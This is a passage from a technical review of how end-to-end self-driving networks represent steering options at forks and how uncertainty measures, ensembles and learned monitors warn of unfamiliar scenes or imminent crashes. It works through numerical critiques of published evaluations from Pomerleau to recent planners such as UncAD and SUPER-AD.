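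Pomerleau (1992), in *Neural Network Perception for Mobile Robot Guidance*, compared this design with a network that had a single output unit for the steering direction. With one output unit, all four hidden units became versions of the same detector of whether the road lay to the left or the right. With a row of output units, a hidden unit could respond to roads in several positions and support several directions at once. The choice of output can therefore limit which options a network represents internally, as well as which ones an assessor can see.

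Pomerleau used the shape of the network's output to estimate how reliable it was. His method finds the ideal hill of activation closest to the actual output and adds up the squared differences between the two, using each unit's total input before the activation function compresses it. Averaged over trials on different roads, this score had a correlation of 0.82 with the network's steering error, measured as the difference in curvature between the network's direction and the driver's. The correlation was only about 0.3 when he trained a network to activate a single unit per image instead of a hill.

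At a fork, the network produced two hills and the score rose sharply, because two hills don't resemble one. Pomerleau describes the network as confused there. But the "steering error" is also large when the driver takes one road and the network steers toward the other, although both choices are valid. The score doesn't distinguish this case from a real mistake. The score was also high when a network trained on single-lane roads was used on a two-lane road. In that case the output had one hill without a sharp peak, so an assessor has to look at the output's shape to tell the two situations apart.

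A map module could still use the sudden rise as a sign that the car had reached a junction, then choose between the hills using a rough command such as "turn right at this intersection". The system drove a 400-metre course with three intersections this way. This is fairly good evidence that the hills corresponded to real roads, because the car had to follow the one it selected. It is also an early example of using a route command to resolve a choice that the camera image leaves open.

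Pomerleau also found a case in which the output stayed single-peaked when perhaps it shouldn't have. He trained a network on artificial pictures of two-lane roads with unbroken lane markings, then showed it one in which a large section of the right-hand marking was missing. The output barely changed, and was even slightly closer to an ideal hill than before. He pointed out that such a gap could be an exit that the car should take. The training pictures included no exits, so the network could not have learned from them to associate a gap with turning right. The output doesn't show whether the hidden units registered the gap, because the network could steer straight ahead whether or not it detected one.

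### Distributions at real junctions

Xu and colleagues later showed two-peaked distributions on ordinary dashcam videos, including the left turn in which their network gave almost no probability to directions between turning and going straight. As the car completed the turn, the option of going straight disappeared. In another video, the network gave no probability to turning right while there was a pavement on that side, but gave it some once the car had reached the intersection.

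These sequences are close to a matched comparison, because the street, the light and the car are the same before and after. However, the network receives a series of frames, which also show how the car is moving. When it stops predicting that the car can go straight, it may be responding only to the car having already turned most of the way, and not to the intersection. The car's motion less easily explains why the right turn appears, although slowing down can also be a sign of a turn. Xu and colleagues present these sequences as individual examples and don't count how often the modes match the available directions.

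Amini, Rosman and colleagues (2018), in *Variational End-to-End Navigation and Localization*, came closer to the full procedure. They trained a network on 25 km of suburban driving and tested it on different roads and intersections. Its output is a mixture of three Gaussians over the curvature of the car's path, with a penalty on the weights that discourages unnecessary components. In their examples, the network used one component to follow a lane and several at forks, turns and intersections. It also handled a roundabout, although the training data contained none.

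However, these extra components may come from the map rather than the camera. Besides the images, the network receives a small map of the surrounding roads, cropped to the car's estimated position and heading, which shows a fork as two diverging white lines. A network could learn to add a component wherever the lines divide and use the camera only to stay in its lane. To test this, an assessor could pair the camera image of a fork with the map of a straight road, and vice versa. If the second peak appears only with the map of the fork, whatever the camera shows, the test has measured the network's response to the map.

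Amini and colleagues also plotted the density that the network gave to the driver's actual path along the test route. It fell before intersections, which they attribute to the probability spreading over more possible paths. Splitting one peak into two equally likely peaks of the same width would halve the density at the chosen path, but doubling the width of a single Gaussian would also halve its peak density. The drop is therefore consistent with the network having recognised two options, but confirming this would require counting the peaks at each intersection.

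When the map also highlights the intended route, a separate part of the network outputs one steering command. Using this output, a full-size car drove a test track of about 1 km with nine intersections. A model given a route should behave this way, but a single number doesn't show what probability the network would still give to the other roads.

### Hoffmann and Klein's fork

Hoffmann and Klein applied the idea to a cleaned highway data image in which the road divides and a driver can keep straight or turn right. They plotted the densities from both versions of the IC-NLM, from MC dropout and from a mixture density network (MDN). Both IC-NLMs gave some probability to the right turn. MC dropout and the MDN produced almost single-peaked densities, and Hoffmann and Klein concluded that these two methods "seem to have a limited understanding" of a parting lane.

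This is weak evidence for such a conclusion, because it comes from one image, without a matched scene where the road doesn't divide. We therefore can't tell whether the IC-NLMs would also put probability on a right turn there. The two IC-NLMs' results aren't independent either, because both models use the same trained PilotNet and the same overall distribution of steering angles, and differ only in the prior for the last layer.

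The image also comes from the training set. A flexible model may have learned what the driver did in that frame, or in the nearly identical frames around it, and predict a narrow peak at that action. The same model might predict two peaks at a fork it had never seen. Testing on a training image could therefore penalise the MDN for fitting its data closely.

Even without memorisation, a single peak may have been the right forecast. If nearly all the recorded drivers passed this exit, an accurate predictive density would have almost all its probability on going straight. When Hoffmann and Klein removed lane changes from the data, they may also have removed some drives that took an exit, which would have had a similar effect. They don't report how many drivers turned right at this fork. If it was 1%, the MDN's almost single-peaked density could be more accurate than an IC-NLM density with a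 clear second peak.

A model can also put probability on the exit without recognising it. If 5% of all recorded angles are like the one needed for the exit, the base-rate forecast assigns 5% to such angles in every scene, including the fork. An assessor would therefore have to show that the model assigns the exit more than this base rate at the fork, and that the increase is absent or much smaller in matched scenes.

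The methods also differ in the shapes of predictive distribution they can represent. MC dropout on a squared-error network usually averages the two branches, so its single peak is almost no evidence of what the network has recognised. A single peak from an MDN with 50 components is more informative, because the MDN could easily represent two roads, though the doubts about the training data still apply. The IC-NLM can also produce two peaks, but only in certain places.

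### Where the IC-NLM's peaks come from

It follows from Hoffmann and Klein's method, though they don't argue this, that the shape of the overall distribution of steering angles largely fixes where a second peak can lie. In the IC-NLM, the image changes only the factor that multiplies the overall density, through the centre *m*(*x*) and the spread *s*(*x*), and that factor has a single maximum as long as *s* is below 1.

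Suppose that 95% of the recorded angles follow a Gaussian with mean 0° and standard deviation 2°, and the other 5% follow one with mean 15° and the same standard deviation. The first group is ordinary lane keeping and the second is drivers taking exits. The groups barely overlap, so the exits occupy the top 5% of the distribution, which corresponds to scores above 1.645. The probability that the IC-NLM gives to the exit group is therefore about

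$$1-\Phi\!\left(\frac{1.645-m}{s}\right).$$

With a spread of *s* = 0.5, different values of *m* give the following densities.

| Centre *m* | Probability in the exit group | Position of the lane-keeping peak | Position of the exit peak |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 10% | 2.1° | 14.2° |
| 1.5 | 39% | 3.0° | 15.1° |
| 2.0 | 76% | 3.6° | 16.3° |

Raising *m* from 1.0 to 1.5 almost quadruples the probability of the exit. The exit's peak moves by less than a degree because almost no recorded angles lie between the two groups, so the density there stays close to zero even after it is multiplied.

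If the exit in the image leaves the highway at 8° instead of 15°, the peak stays near 15°. With *m* = 1.5, the density at 8° is about 140 times lower than at 15°, so the model gives almost no probability to the angle that a driver would need. If the exit is on the left, at −15°, the IC-NLM can't show a peak for it because the overall distribution has no group of angles there. PilotNet might recognise both exits even though the IC-NLM can't represent them.

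The lane-keeping peak also ends up in the wrong place. To assign half of the probability to the exit, the model needs an *m* of about 1.64, which moves that peak to 3.2°. At a real fork, drivers who stay on a straight highway would still steer at about 0°. The model cannot produce a density with half of its probability around 0° and half around 15° with this overall distribution and spread, because raising *m* shifts both groups to the right.

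That shift also makes a second peak hard to interpret. A larger *m* means the image suggests steering further to the right than usual. An exit on the right or an ordinary right-hand bend could have this effect. Two images with the same *m* and *s* get the same density, even if only one of them contains a fork.

Real highway data may not contain a separate group of exit angles, but the IC-NLM's density can have a second peak without one. Suppose the overall distribution has a single peak at 0°, with 60% of the angles having a standard deviation of 0.5° and 40% having a standard deviation of 4°. With *m* = 1.5 and *s* = 0.5, the IC-NLM's density has peaks near 0.8° and 4.2°, and between them it drops by about a third from the height of the lower peak. Counting every visible peak would give two options in what could be a gentle bend. The stricter rule above, which requires a drop of at least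 half, would reject the second peak.

The recorded highway angles have a sharper centre than a Gaussian. In the validation data, 65% of angles are within two degrees of straight ahead and 33% are within half a degree. A Gaussian with the same 65% within two degrees would have only about 18% within half a degree. Whether this difference is enough to produce false second peaks depends on the exact distribution and on the values of *m* and *s*, which an assessor with access to the model could check.

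### Controls for the fork test

The most direct control is to test exits that leave at different angles, on both sides of the road. If the model responds to the position of the exit, its second peak should move from scene to scene. In the example with exits at 15°, the IC-NLM's peak would stay in roughly the same place, so the test would expose the problem.

An assessor can also search the rest of the data for images with nearly the same *m* and *s* as the fork. This takes little work because the model already computes both numbers for every image. If the search finds ordinary bends, the density at the fork can't be evidence that the model recognised a fork, because the bends get nearly the same density. The evidence is much stronger if the search finds only other forks and exits, even though the peak may be at the wrong angle.

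Another control keeps *m* and *s* fixed and changes the overall distribution. Moving the group of exit angles from 15° to 20° in the formula would move the second peak to about 20° without any change to the image or to PilotNet. Removing the group would remove the peak. This would show how much the second peak's position depends on data from other roads. The control requires no retraining because it changes only the final formula, which turns *m* and *s* into a density.

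Engineers could test what PilotNet itself has recognised by training a small MDN on the ten features that the IC-NLM uses, leaving the rest of the network unchanged. This MDN could place its peaks at any angle. If it showed a second peak at 8° for an exit at 8° and none in the matched scenes, the features would have to contain information about the exit that the IC-NLM's formula can't express. A single peak would be harder to interpret, because PilotNet learned its features by minimising a squared error and may have reduced the fork to an average steering score before it computed those ten features. Training the same MDN on an earlier layer could help locate where that happened, with the usual precautions for probes.

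The original comparison between the IC-NLM and the MDN would also be fairer on held-out forks where the assessor knows how many drivers took each branch. A second peak would improve the log score there only if it was in the right place and had roughly the right probability. An IC-NLM that put 39% of its probability near 15° would score worse than a single-peaked MDN if every driver had gone straight on, and would score badly if the drivers who turned off had steered at 8°.

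## Unfamiliar scenes and warnings of error

At a fork, an assessor can test whether a model's predictive distribution includes several valid manoeuvres. An assessor can also test whether the model's uncertainty rises on roads it hasn't learned, and before it makes a mistake. Unfamiliarity and error don't always occur together. A model may drive through its first snowfall without trouble, making an alarm unnecessary, or it may run off a road that appears many times in its training data. An assessor therefore needs to record both how unfamiliar a scene is and how well the model drives in it.

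### Redrawing the input

Pomerleau's *Input Reconstruction Reliability Estimation* (1992) measures familiarity by adding a second set of outputs to ALVINN, so that the network reproduces its input camera image as well as choosing a steering direction. All 960 values of the 30-row, 32-column image must pass through a small number of hidden units. These units can't represent arbitrary images, so training makes them encode features that recur in the training images, such as road edges and lane markings. As a result, the network reconstructs familiar roads more accurately than unfamiliar ones.

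Pomerleau compared the original image *I* with the redrawn image *R* using their correlation,

$$\rho(I,R)=\frac{\overline{IR}-\bar I\,\bar R}{\sigma_I\,\sigma_R},$$

where the bars are averages over all the pixels and σ is the standard deviation of the pixel values. For a four-pixel image (0, 0, 1, 1), the paler copy (0.2, 0.2, 0.6, 0.6) has a correlation of 1, while (0, 1, 0, 1) has a correlation of 0. A change in overall brightness or contrast therefore doesn't count as an error, but putting the road edge in the wrong place does.

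He tested this with a network trained on single-lane roads, on a quarter-mile stretch that begins as a single-lane path and becomes a two-lane street. The reconstruction error, 1 − ρ, correlated at 0.92 with the steering error, measured as the difference in curvature between the network's steering and a person's.

Both errors rise where the road widens, which could by itself produce a correlation this high. If both errors rose by one unit halfway along the road and otherwise varied independently with a standard deviation of 0.15 units, their correlation would also be about 0.92. Within either half, though, the reconstruction error would not help predict steering mistakes. The result is good evidence that reconstruction detects a new type of road, but weaker evidence that it detects individual mistakes.

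Reconstruction also failed at a fork, which the network had not encountered in training. The quality of the reconstruction could help an assessor interpret a steering output with two hills of activation. A good reconstruction suggests a fork that the network has learned, while a poor one suggests that the output may not be reliable. Pomerleau proposed recognising forks from the characteristic mistakes in the reconstructed image.

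His group's test vehicle used the measure to slow down when reconstruction was poor. It could also switch between networks trained on different roads by choosing the one that redrew the current image best. It drove this way on one-, two- and four-lane roads at up to 30 miles per hour. If no network redrew the image well, the system could detect that none suited the road.

The method depends on the network being small and narrowly trained, because a large enough network might reconstruct almost any image. In *Reliability Estimation for Neural Network Based Autonomous Driving*, Pomerleau (1994) limits his claims for it to a "restricted class" of networks. Reconstructing the input also forces the hidden units to encode details that don't matter for steering. Pomerleau saw no harm from this in his tests, but suggested giving the reconstruction its own hidden units if it became a problem.

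SelfOracle, a more recent monitor, uses a separate network to reconstruct the camera images. This leaves the driving network unchanged, but the monitor no longer has access to what the driving network has encoded, so a new billboard could raise the alarm without affecting the steering.

### One unknown lane pattern

Hoffmann and Klein looked at the densities for a single image with a lane pattern that was not in the training data. The image came from the validation part of their raw highway recordings. MC dropout, the mixture density network (MDN) and both versions of the IC-NLM gave broad densities, and the MDN favoured no particular steering angle. Hoffmann and Klein conclude that all the methods correctly show high uncertainty for this image.

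One image can show that a method sometimes gives a broad density in an unfamiliar scene, but not how often it does. A method that did so in only 5% of such scenes would still pass a single test one time in 20. Success on all of 20 independently chosen scenes would rule out a rate below about 86% with 95% confidence.

The test also needs familiar images for comparison, because models trained on the raw recordings might give fairly broad densities on ordinary stretches too. Those recordings include lane changes that a model can't predict from the camera image. On the cleaned data, the variances of MC dropout and the ridge IC-NLM had almost no relation to error, and one broad density does not outweigh that result.

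The density's width also does not show which kind of uncertainty caused it. In the IC-NLM, the width mostly represents aleatoric uncertainty, and the formula for it could give a narrower density for another unfamiliar image.

### Mutual information before a crash

Michelmore and colleagues tested MC dropout as a warning signal on a larger set of scenes, in the Udacity driving simulator. They collected 24,496 front-camera images, set aside a random 20% for testing, and used the rest to train their two versions of PilotNet, one that outputs a single steering angle and one with 200 bins. They ran each image through the network 128 times with 5% of the units switched off. The angle network crashed about twice per lap, and the binned network crashed once per lap or less.

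The warning signal for the angle network was the variance of the 128 outputs. For the binned network, Michelmore and colleagues compared several signals, including predictive entropy and mutual information. Mutual information measures only how much the passes disagree, so it should rise on a road the network has not learned but, unlike entropy, stay low at a familiar fork.

They drew the network's chosen direction on 200 test images as a straight line, about as long as the distance the car would travel in three seconds. If the line left the road, they labelled the image unsafe. They measured how well each signal separated safe from unsafe images using the area under the receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve. This area is the probability that a randomly chosen unsafe image has a higher uncertainty than a randomly chosen safe one, so 0.5 is no better than guessing. The area was 0.64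 for the variance and 0.77 for mutual information. They also set a threshold of 3.51 for entropy but gave no area for it in the text. With natural logarithms, a distribution spread evenly over about 33 bins, or 8° of steering, would have this entropy.

The difference between 0.64 and 0.77 may not come from the choice of signal. Variance and mutual information both measure disagreement between passes, but they come from different networks, which make different mistakes. The sample is also small: if 40 of the 200 images were unsafe for each network, each area would have a standard error of about 0.05, and the difference would be just under twice its own standard error.

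The labels are also weak on sharp bends, where a straight line drawn at the correct steering angle can leave the road within three seconds, so a signal might score well partly by detecting bends. The test images are a random sample from the same data as the training images, so the experiment mostly concerns mistakes on familiar roads.

Michelmore and colleagues then recorded the uncertainty in the seconds before crashes and compared it with normal driving. Mutual information predicted crashes best three seconds ahead. With a threshold of 0.501, it flagged 73% of the cases that led to a crash and 28% of those that didn't. The table shows the first five crashes.

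| Crash | Mutual information first passed the threshold | Clearest peak |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3.5 s before | 3.0 s before |
| 2 | 7.5 s before | 5.2 s before |
| 3 | 7.0 s before | 2.7 s before |
| 4 | 6.5 s before | 1.2 s before |
| 5 | 6.7 s before | 4.5 s before |

Most of the early threshold crossings would probably have occurred without a crash, so they are weak evidence of a long warning time. If normal driving gives a false flag 28% of the time, and we count only one independent reading per second, the chance of at least one false flag in any seven seconds is 1 − 0.72⁷, or 90%. The peaks are somewhat more informative, but they occur anywhere from about one to five seconds before the crash, and a monitor can't identify a peak until the signal has started to fall.

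### How many alarms a driver would get

The threshold that Michelmore and colleagues chose for the labelled images, 0.612, detects 81% of unsafe images and also has a false-positive rate of 28%. The simulator sends six frames per second, so in safe driving this gives

$$6\times 60\times 0.28\approx 100$$

false flags per minute. A driver would very quickly switch such a warning off.

Pooling frames can reduce the number of alarms, but it helps less when the frames are similar. Suppose the monitor sounds an alarm only if at least four of the six frames in a second are above the threshold. If the frames were independent, false alarms would fall to about 6% of seconds, or three per minute, and the monitor would detect 91% of unsafe seconds. If all six frames always agreed, pooling would not improve the error rates, and the driver would get about 17 false alarms per minute. Frames a sixth of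 a second apart look very similar, so the real figure is probably closer to 17 than to three.

Raising an alarm whenever any one frame passes the same threshold would cause even more false alarms, in about 86% of seconds if the frames were independent. A monitor can still use the highest reading in each second if its engineers set a new threshold for the pooled readings.

### Disagreement between trained networks

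Later work mostly supports the idea that disagreement can signal trouble, but finds that separately trained networks provide a better signal than dropout. Filos, Tigas and colleagues (2020), in *Can Autonomous Vehicles Identify, Recover From, and Adapt to Distribution Shifts?*, trained an ensemble on one town in the CARLA simulator, then tested it on roads with features absent from that town, such as roundabouts, hills and unusual turns. Each copy *k* in the ensemble assigns a density *q* to a proposed path *y*, given the scene *x*. The warning signal is the variance of the log densities across copies:

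$$u(y)=\operatorname{Var}_k\left[\log q_k(y\mid x)\right].$$

Suppose three copies of the model assign log densities of −1.0, −1.1 and −1.2 to a path on a familiar road. The variance is below 0.01. At a roundabout, they might assign −1.0, −1.2 and −9.0, with a variance of about 14. An engineer who had only the first copy would notice no difference between the two scenes, because it gives −1.0 in both.

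Filos and colleagues collected 50 crashes for each method and examined the signal four seconds before impact. The ensemble's variance was a useful detector, but a single model's log-likelihood was not. This fits the example, because a single network can assign a high probability density to a disastrous path.

They also used the disagreement to choose safer paths. One version of their planner rates each path by the lowest density any copy gives it, then takes the path with the highest rating. It completed 87% of the unusual turns and 42% of the roundabouts without an infraction, compared with 74% and 20% for a single-model planner.

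Grewal, Tonella and Stocco (2024), in *Predicting Safety Misbehaviours in Autonomous Driving Systems using Uncertainty Quantification*, compared MC dropout and ensembles. They trained PilotNet-style networks only on sunny driving and ran them at 30 mph in the Udacity simulator. The comparison used 265 failures in which the car left the track. Some occurred in rain, fog, snow or darkness, and others in sunshine with driving networks that contained deliberately introduced faults.

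Grewal and colleagues' monitor divides the drive into one-second windows and keeps the highest uncertainty in each. They set the alarm threshold using normal sunny driving, without any examples of failures. They also compare their monitor with SelfOracle and with ThirdEye, a monitor based on heatmaps. In the table, recall is the share of failures that a monitor predicted, and precision is the share of its alarms that were correct.

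| Monitor | Precision, 1 s ahead | Recall, 1 s ahead | Precision, 3 s ahead | Recall, 3 s ahead |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MC dropout, 32 passes | 39% | 98% | 34% | 83% |
| Ensemble of 5 | 81% | 100% | 71% | 84% |
| Ensemble of 50 | 100% | 100% | 89% | 84% |
| SelfOracle | 67% | 94% | 53% | 64% |
| ThirdEye | 25% | 93% | 24% | 82% |

MC dropout predicted almost as many failures three seconds ahead as the ensembles did, but about two thirds of its alarms were false. Using 128 passes instead of 32 did not help. The ensemble of five was also faster, taking 2.5 milliseconds per image compared with 13.6 for 32 dropout passes, because its five networks can run at the same time. Each of these networks outputs a single steering angle, so their average can't show both branches of a fork, but their disagreement can still be a good warning.

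High recall in snow or darkness is not very surprising, since a monitor that simply detected snow would raise an alarm before every failure in snow. Sunshine is a harder test, and there the ensemble of five predicted 81% of failures three seconds ahead with no false alarms.

However, the failures come from simulations recorded for earlier studies, so the ensembles were scoring images from drives steered by other networks. Disagreement within the ensembles may have risen because the car was drifting into positions that are rare in good driving. Such a rise is useful for a monitor, but it isn't direct evidence that a network becomes uncertain before its own mistakes.

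The precision figures also depend on how common failures are in the test. The ensemble of five used a threshold that should allow one false alarm per 1,000 one-second windows of normal driving, or 3.6 per hour. If a car fails once in 100 hours, the driver gets about 360 false alarms for every real failure, and the precision is 0.3% even if the monitor catches every failure. The strictest threshold that Grewal and colleagues tried would give one false alarm about every 28 hours, but that rate also has to hold outside sunny weather on a closed track.

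### Monitors that learn from failures

Another approach is to train a monitor on examples of failure. *Structured Representation Probing for Risk Anticipation in End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (Liang, Lou and colleagues, 2026) adds such a monitor to each of three planners, including UniAD and VAD, without changing the planners. The monitor is a linear probe on the activations that represent other road users, the car's plan and the map. It learns to predict whether the car will have a collision, break a traffic rule or leave its route within the next two seconds.

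A scene can contain many harmless objects and one dangerous one, so the monitor must combine their risk scores ℓ without losing the dangerous one. Liang and colleagues use

$$g=\log\left(\frac1N\sum_{n=1}^{N}e^{\ell_n}\right).$$

If 99 elements have a score of −4 and one has a score of 4, the plain average is −3.92, which corresponds to a failure probability of 2%. The formula gives −0.57, or about 36%.

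On DriveTransformer, the third planner, the probe had an area under the ROC curve of 0.833, compared with 0.715 for temporal consistency, a simpler monitor that measures how much the planner's recent plans and controls change. But when false alarms were limited to 5% of safe frames, the two monitors warned of almost the same share of failures, 49.7% for the probe and 50.5% for temporal consistency.

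The probe's average warning time was 0.70 seconds, counting a missed failure as zero. For the failures it caught, the average was about 1.4 seconds. At 20 frames per second, a 5% false-positive rate means up to 60 false flags per minute. The comparison uses thresholds set on the test routes, so performance could be worse with a threshold chosen beforehand.

A probe of this kind might catch mistakes that the planner makes without being uncertain. Alpamayo-1.5 planned a path straight into an obstacle that its activations clearly indicated, and a monitor with access to both the activations and the plan could learn to recognise this combination. However, the monitor learns only from the kinds of failure in its training data. Because it detects errors, an alarm is not evidence that the planner's own predictive distribution is broad.

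In *Self-Aware Trajectory Prediction for Safe Autonomous Driving*, Shao, Li and Wang (2023) freeze a network that predicts the paths of other road users, then train a second network to estimate how many metres off each prediction will be. An engineer can act on an error in metres more easily than on an abstract uncertainty score, but the estimate may be wrong in scenes unlike the training data.

A monitor that raises too many false alarms to be used for interrupting a driver can still help engineers find a model's failures in simulation before it goes on the road, because a false alarm in simulation wastes only some computing time. *Foresee*, the method in *Misbehavior Forecasting for Focused Autonomous Driving Systems Testing* (2025), identifies risky moments in simulated drives and concentrates further testing on them. Across two end-to-end driving models, it achieved a failure rate 129%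 higher than random selection and 38% higher than selection with SelfOracle.

### What happens after an alarm

Hoffmann and Klein suggest switching to manual control when uncertainty is high. The driver then needs enough time to look up, understand the situation and act. Grewal and colleagues cite earlier work in the Udacity simulator in which three seconds were enough to avoid a failure at 30 mph (48 km/h). In three seconds, a car covers about 40 metres at that speed and 90 metres at 108 km/h.

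The takeover itself is hard to predict. *Adaptive Bounded-Rationality Modeling of Early-Stage Takeover in Shared-Control Driving* (2026) argues that a driver's mental state changes quickly in the first three seconds after a handover, and that the past takeovers used to train models often don't include such conditions. A warning three seconds before a crash could therefore put the driver in control while their mental state is still changing quickly. After a successful warning from the probe on DriveTransformer, the car would typically crash or break a rule within a second and a half.

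Filos and colleagues tested a version of their planner that queries an expert when the ensemble's variance passes a threshold, then learns from the expert's response. Its success rate rose as it received more demonstrations. But the expert was CARLA's own autopilot, and a distracted human driver would need more time to respond. Filos and colleagues also note that a network updated this way can forget what it learned earlier.

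A car without a driver has to slow down or stop instead. EnDfuser's rule is to brake when its candidate paths have very different speeds. Wintel and colleagues found that thresholds below about 0.3 reduced the share of the route that the car completed. Too many alarms are therefore a problem here too, and braking for no visible reason can be dangerous if another car is close behind.

Records of human takeovers give some idea of what such a warning system would have to cover. *Improving While Deployed* (2026) uses logs from an end-to-end model that drove under human supervision. Navigation accounted for 35.8% of the driving issues in the raw logs and lane changes for 33.5%, and obstacle avoidance was another major category. A monitor that detected only unfamiliar scenes would miss many of these cases. For example, a driver may take over because the car is in the wrong lane for its exit, even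 though the road looks familiar and no crash is near.

### Confident errors

None of these uncertainty measures can be relied on to warn about an object that the network never registered. Suppose *h*(*x*) stands for the activations that a network computes from image *x*, and the rest of the network turns them into a predictive distribution. If a street with a pedestrian and the same street without one produce identical activations, then

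$$h(x_1)=h(x_2)\quad\Longrightarrow\quad \hat p(y\mid x_1)=\hat p(y\mid x_2).$$

The two distributions have the same peaks, width and entropy. If the network drives straight on with high confidence when the street is empty, it will do so just as confidently when the pedestrian is there.

Predictive uncertainty may not reveal an error like that of the assisted driving system that mistook a white trailer for bright sky. If a network represents the trailer as sky, its uncertainty about the road ahead can stay low, because an open road under a bright sky is one of the most common scenes in its training data.

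Running the network several times helps only if at least one run detects the object. If each of five copies in an ensemble had a 90% chance of missing it, and their misses were independent, at least one copy would detect it 41% of the time. If that copy then planned to stop while the other four planned to continue at 20 m/s, the standard deviation of the planned speeds would rise from zero to 8 m/s. But all five copies learned from the same recordings and may well miss the same objects, in which case their planned speeds agree and there is no alarm.

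Strange inputs can also make a network highly confident. A softmax that receives outputs of 1 and 0 gives the first option a probability of 73%. If an unusual image produces activations ten times as large, so that the outputs become 10 and 0, the probability rises above 99.99%, even though the network has no new information about the scene.

A network can also detect an object and remain confident in the wrong action. A model that has learned to continue at its current speed may plan to do so with low uncertainty even when a stopped car is in front. EnDfuser collided with another car during a lane change without a rise in variance. This may be an example, but variance alone can't show whether the planner had detected the other car.

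An assessor can look for confident errors by inserting hazards into familiar scenes and recording the model's planned action and its uncertainty. Suppose a model responds correctly to 80 of 100 hazards, and its uncertainty alarm sounds for 12 of the other 20. The remaining eight are dangerous because the model errs without warning the driver or triggering the safety rule. Scoring the alarm only on scenes with high uncertainty would miss these eight.

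Catching confident errors requires a check that doesn't rely on the driving model's own uncertainty. *AURA* (2026), a system in which a person and a navigation model share control, uses a separate image network to mark obstacles, walls and other impassable areas. It draws the planned path onto the camera image and flags the frame for a human takeover if more than 10% of the path overlaps these areas. This check can catch a plan that leads into a wall even when the navigation model is confident in it.

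The separate network can also miss obstacles. If it and the planner each miss 1% of obstacles and their misses are independent, they both miss one obstacle in 10,000. If the same obstacles are hard for both, they could both miss as many as one in 100. Both work from camera images, so both might well miss a white trailer against a bright sky.

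## Uncertainty in a planner's own maps and object predictions

Many end-to-end planners, including UniAD and VAD, output the lanes and road users they detect around the car as well as a path, so an assessor may not need a separate network to see what the model has recognised. *ROSE-Drive* (2026) uses three newer planners, AutoMoT, TransFuser++ and BridgeDrive, which detect objects and label the areas of a top-down view. These outputs are usually part of the model from the start, unlike a probe, which researchers add afterwards.

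Some designs attach an uncertainty to each map element and predicted object. This reflects perception more directly than a distribution over actions does, because it indicates which part of the scene is in doubt. Suppose the steering density gets wider as a car approaches a bend in the rain. The model may be unsure where the kerb is or whether a parked van will pull out, or drivers may take this bend in different ways. If the model's stated uncertainty is 1.5 metres for the kerb's position and 10 centimetres for the van's, its perceptual uncertainty is mostly about the kerb. An assessor can also check the predicted kerb position by measuring the real one, while a steering angle often has no single correct value to check against.

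### UncAD

Yang, Zheng and colleagues (2025), in *UncAD*, added map uncertainty to VAD and to SparseDrive, a similar planner. The map consists of up to 100 lines with 20 points each, which represent road boundaries, lane dividers and pedestrian crossings. For each coordinate of a point, UncAD predicts a position μ and a scale *b*. Together they define a Laplace distribution, which has a sharp peak at μ and gets wider as *b* grows. If the true coordinate is *p*, the training loss is

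$$L=\log(2b)+\frac{|p-\mu|}{b}.$$

Training needs no labels for the uncertainty, because the loss is smallest when *b* equals the average size of the error. If kerb points are off by 1.5 metres on average in heavy rain, *b* = 1.5 gives an average loss of 2.1, while an overconfident *b* = 0.2 gives 6.6.

The planner uses the values of *b* as extra map features when it predicts other vehicles' movements and plans its own path. It also compares candidate paths with the distributions of the boundary points and gives a score of zero to any path that passes where a boundary is fairly likely to be.

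With this comparison, a path could fail the check when a boundary's predicted position is moderately uncertain, but pass when it is extremely uncertain. For example, one metre from the predicted position, measured along one axis, the density is 0.02 per metre if *b* is 0.2 metres, 0.18 if *b* is 1 metre, and 0.08 if *b* is 5 metres.

Yang and colleagues added the parts to VAD step by step and tested each version on recorded nuScenes drives. The last column shows the share of planned steps at which a corner of the car leaves the drivable area.

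| Version | Collision rate | Off the drivable area |
|---|---|---|
| VAD | 0.23% | 1.39% |
| With map uncertainty | 0.25% | 1.01% |
| Also with several candidate paths | 0.19% | 1.06% |
| Also rejecting paths that hit road users | 0.18% | 1.06% |
| Also rejecting paths near uncertain boundaries | 0.17% | 0.80% |

Map uncertainty alone keeps the planned path on the road more often but doesn't reduce collisions, which makes sense because the map contains no other vehicles. The drop from 1.06% to 0.80% may come from checking the road boundary at all, rather than from using uncertainty, because Yang and colleagues describe the previous version as checking paths only against other road users. Testing a version that kept a fixed distance from every boundary would show how much the uncertainty adds.

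### SUPER-AD

Ryu, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *SUPER-AD*, argue that uncertainty attached to map lines is least reliable where the lines themselves are wrong. Their camera-only model instead classifies every pixel of a top-down view. For each pixel and class, it predicts the mean μ and standard deviation σ of the raw score that a softmax turns into a probability. In training, it adds random noise ε to the scores *T* times and averages the resulting probabilities. The loss for a pixel whose true class is *y* is

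$$L=-\log\left(\frac1T\sum_{t=1}^{T}\operatorname{softmax}(\mu+\sigma\varepsilon_t)_y\right).$$

A large σ usually spreads the average probability over several classes. This gives a lower loss than a confident mistake, so the model learns to predict a large σ for pixels it often gets wrong, such as distant ones.

To plan, the model adds up the probabilities of the drivable classes to get *p*, computes the entropy *H* of "drivable or not" in bits, and combines them into a safety score:

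$$S=p\,(1-H)+0.5\,H .$$

A pixel with *p* = 0.99 gets a score of 0.95, one with *p* = 0.9 gets 0.71, and one with *p* = 0.5 gets 0.5. The planner, based on DiffusionDrive, weights each candidate path by the lowest score along it and discards paths that cross non-drivable pixels.

Ryu and colleagues present *H* as a measure of ambiguity, but it depends only on *p*. Because *S* always rises with *p*, ranking paths by their lowest *S* gives the same order as ranking them by their lowest *p*. The formula changes how strongly the planner prefers one path to another, but σ affects the weights only through *p*. An assessor who sees *p* = 0.5 in this map can't tell whether something blocked the view or the pixel looked equally like road and pavement.

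The ablation uses difficult and safety-critical scenes from NAVSIM, scored with the benchmark's second version.

| Version | Score |
|---|---|
| New camera encoder only | 59.70 |
| With the top-down map | 66.55 |
| With the map and its uncertainty | 69.19 |
| With the map and a training term for lane keeping | 67.78 |
| With all three | 69.74 |

The map brings most of the improvement, at 6.85 points. Uncertainty adds 2.64 points, or 1.96 if the model already has the lane-keeping term. A version with uncertainty on map lines scored only 59.02. The paper gives no result for map lines without uncertainty, so we can't tell whether the lines or their uncertainty caused the low score. The paper's text also swaps the names of the two kinds of uncertainty, but its table is clear.

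### UniUncer

*UniUncer* (Gao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) extends the Laplace approach to moving road users. Its model predicts μ and *b* for the points of the map and for the centre and four corners of each road user's box, seen from above. The map part uses the same kind of loss as UncAD, and the road-user part combines that loss with the plain absolute error.

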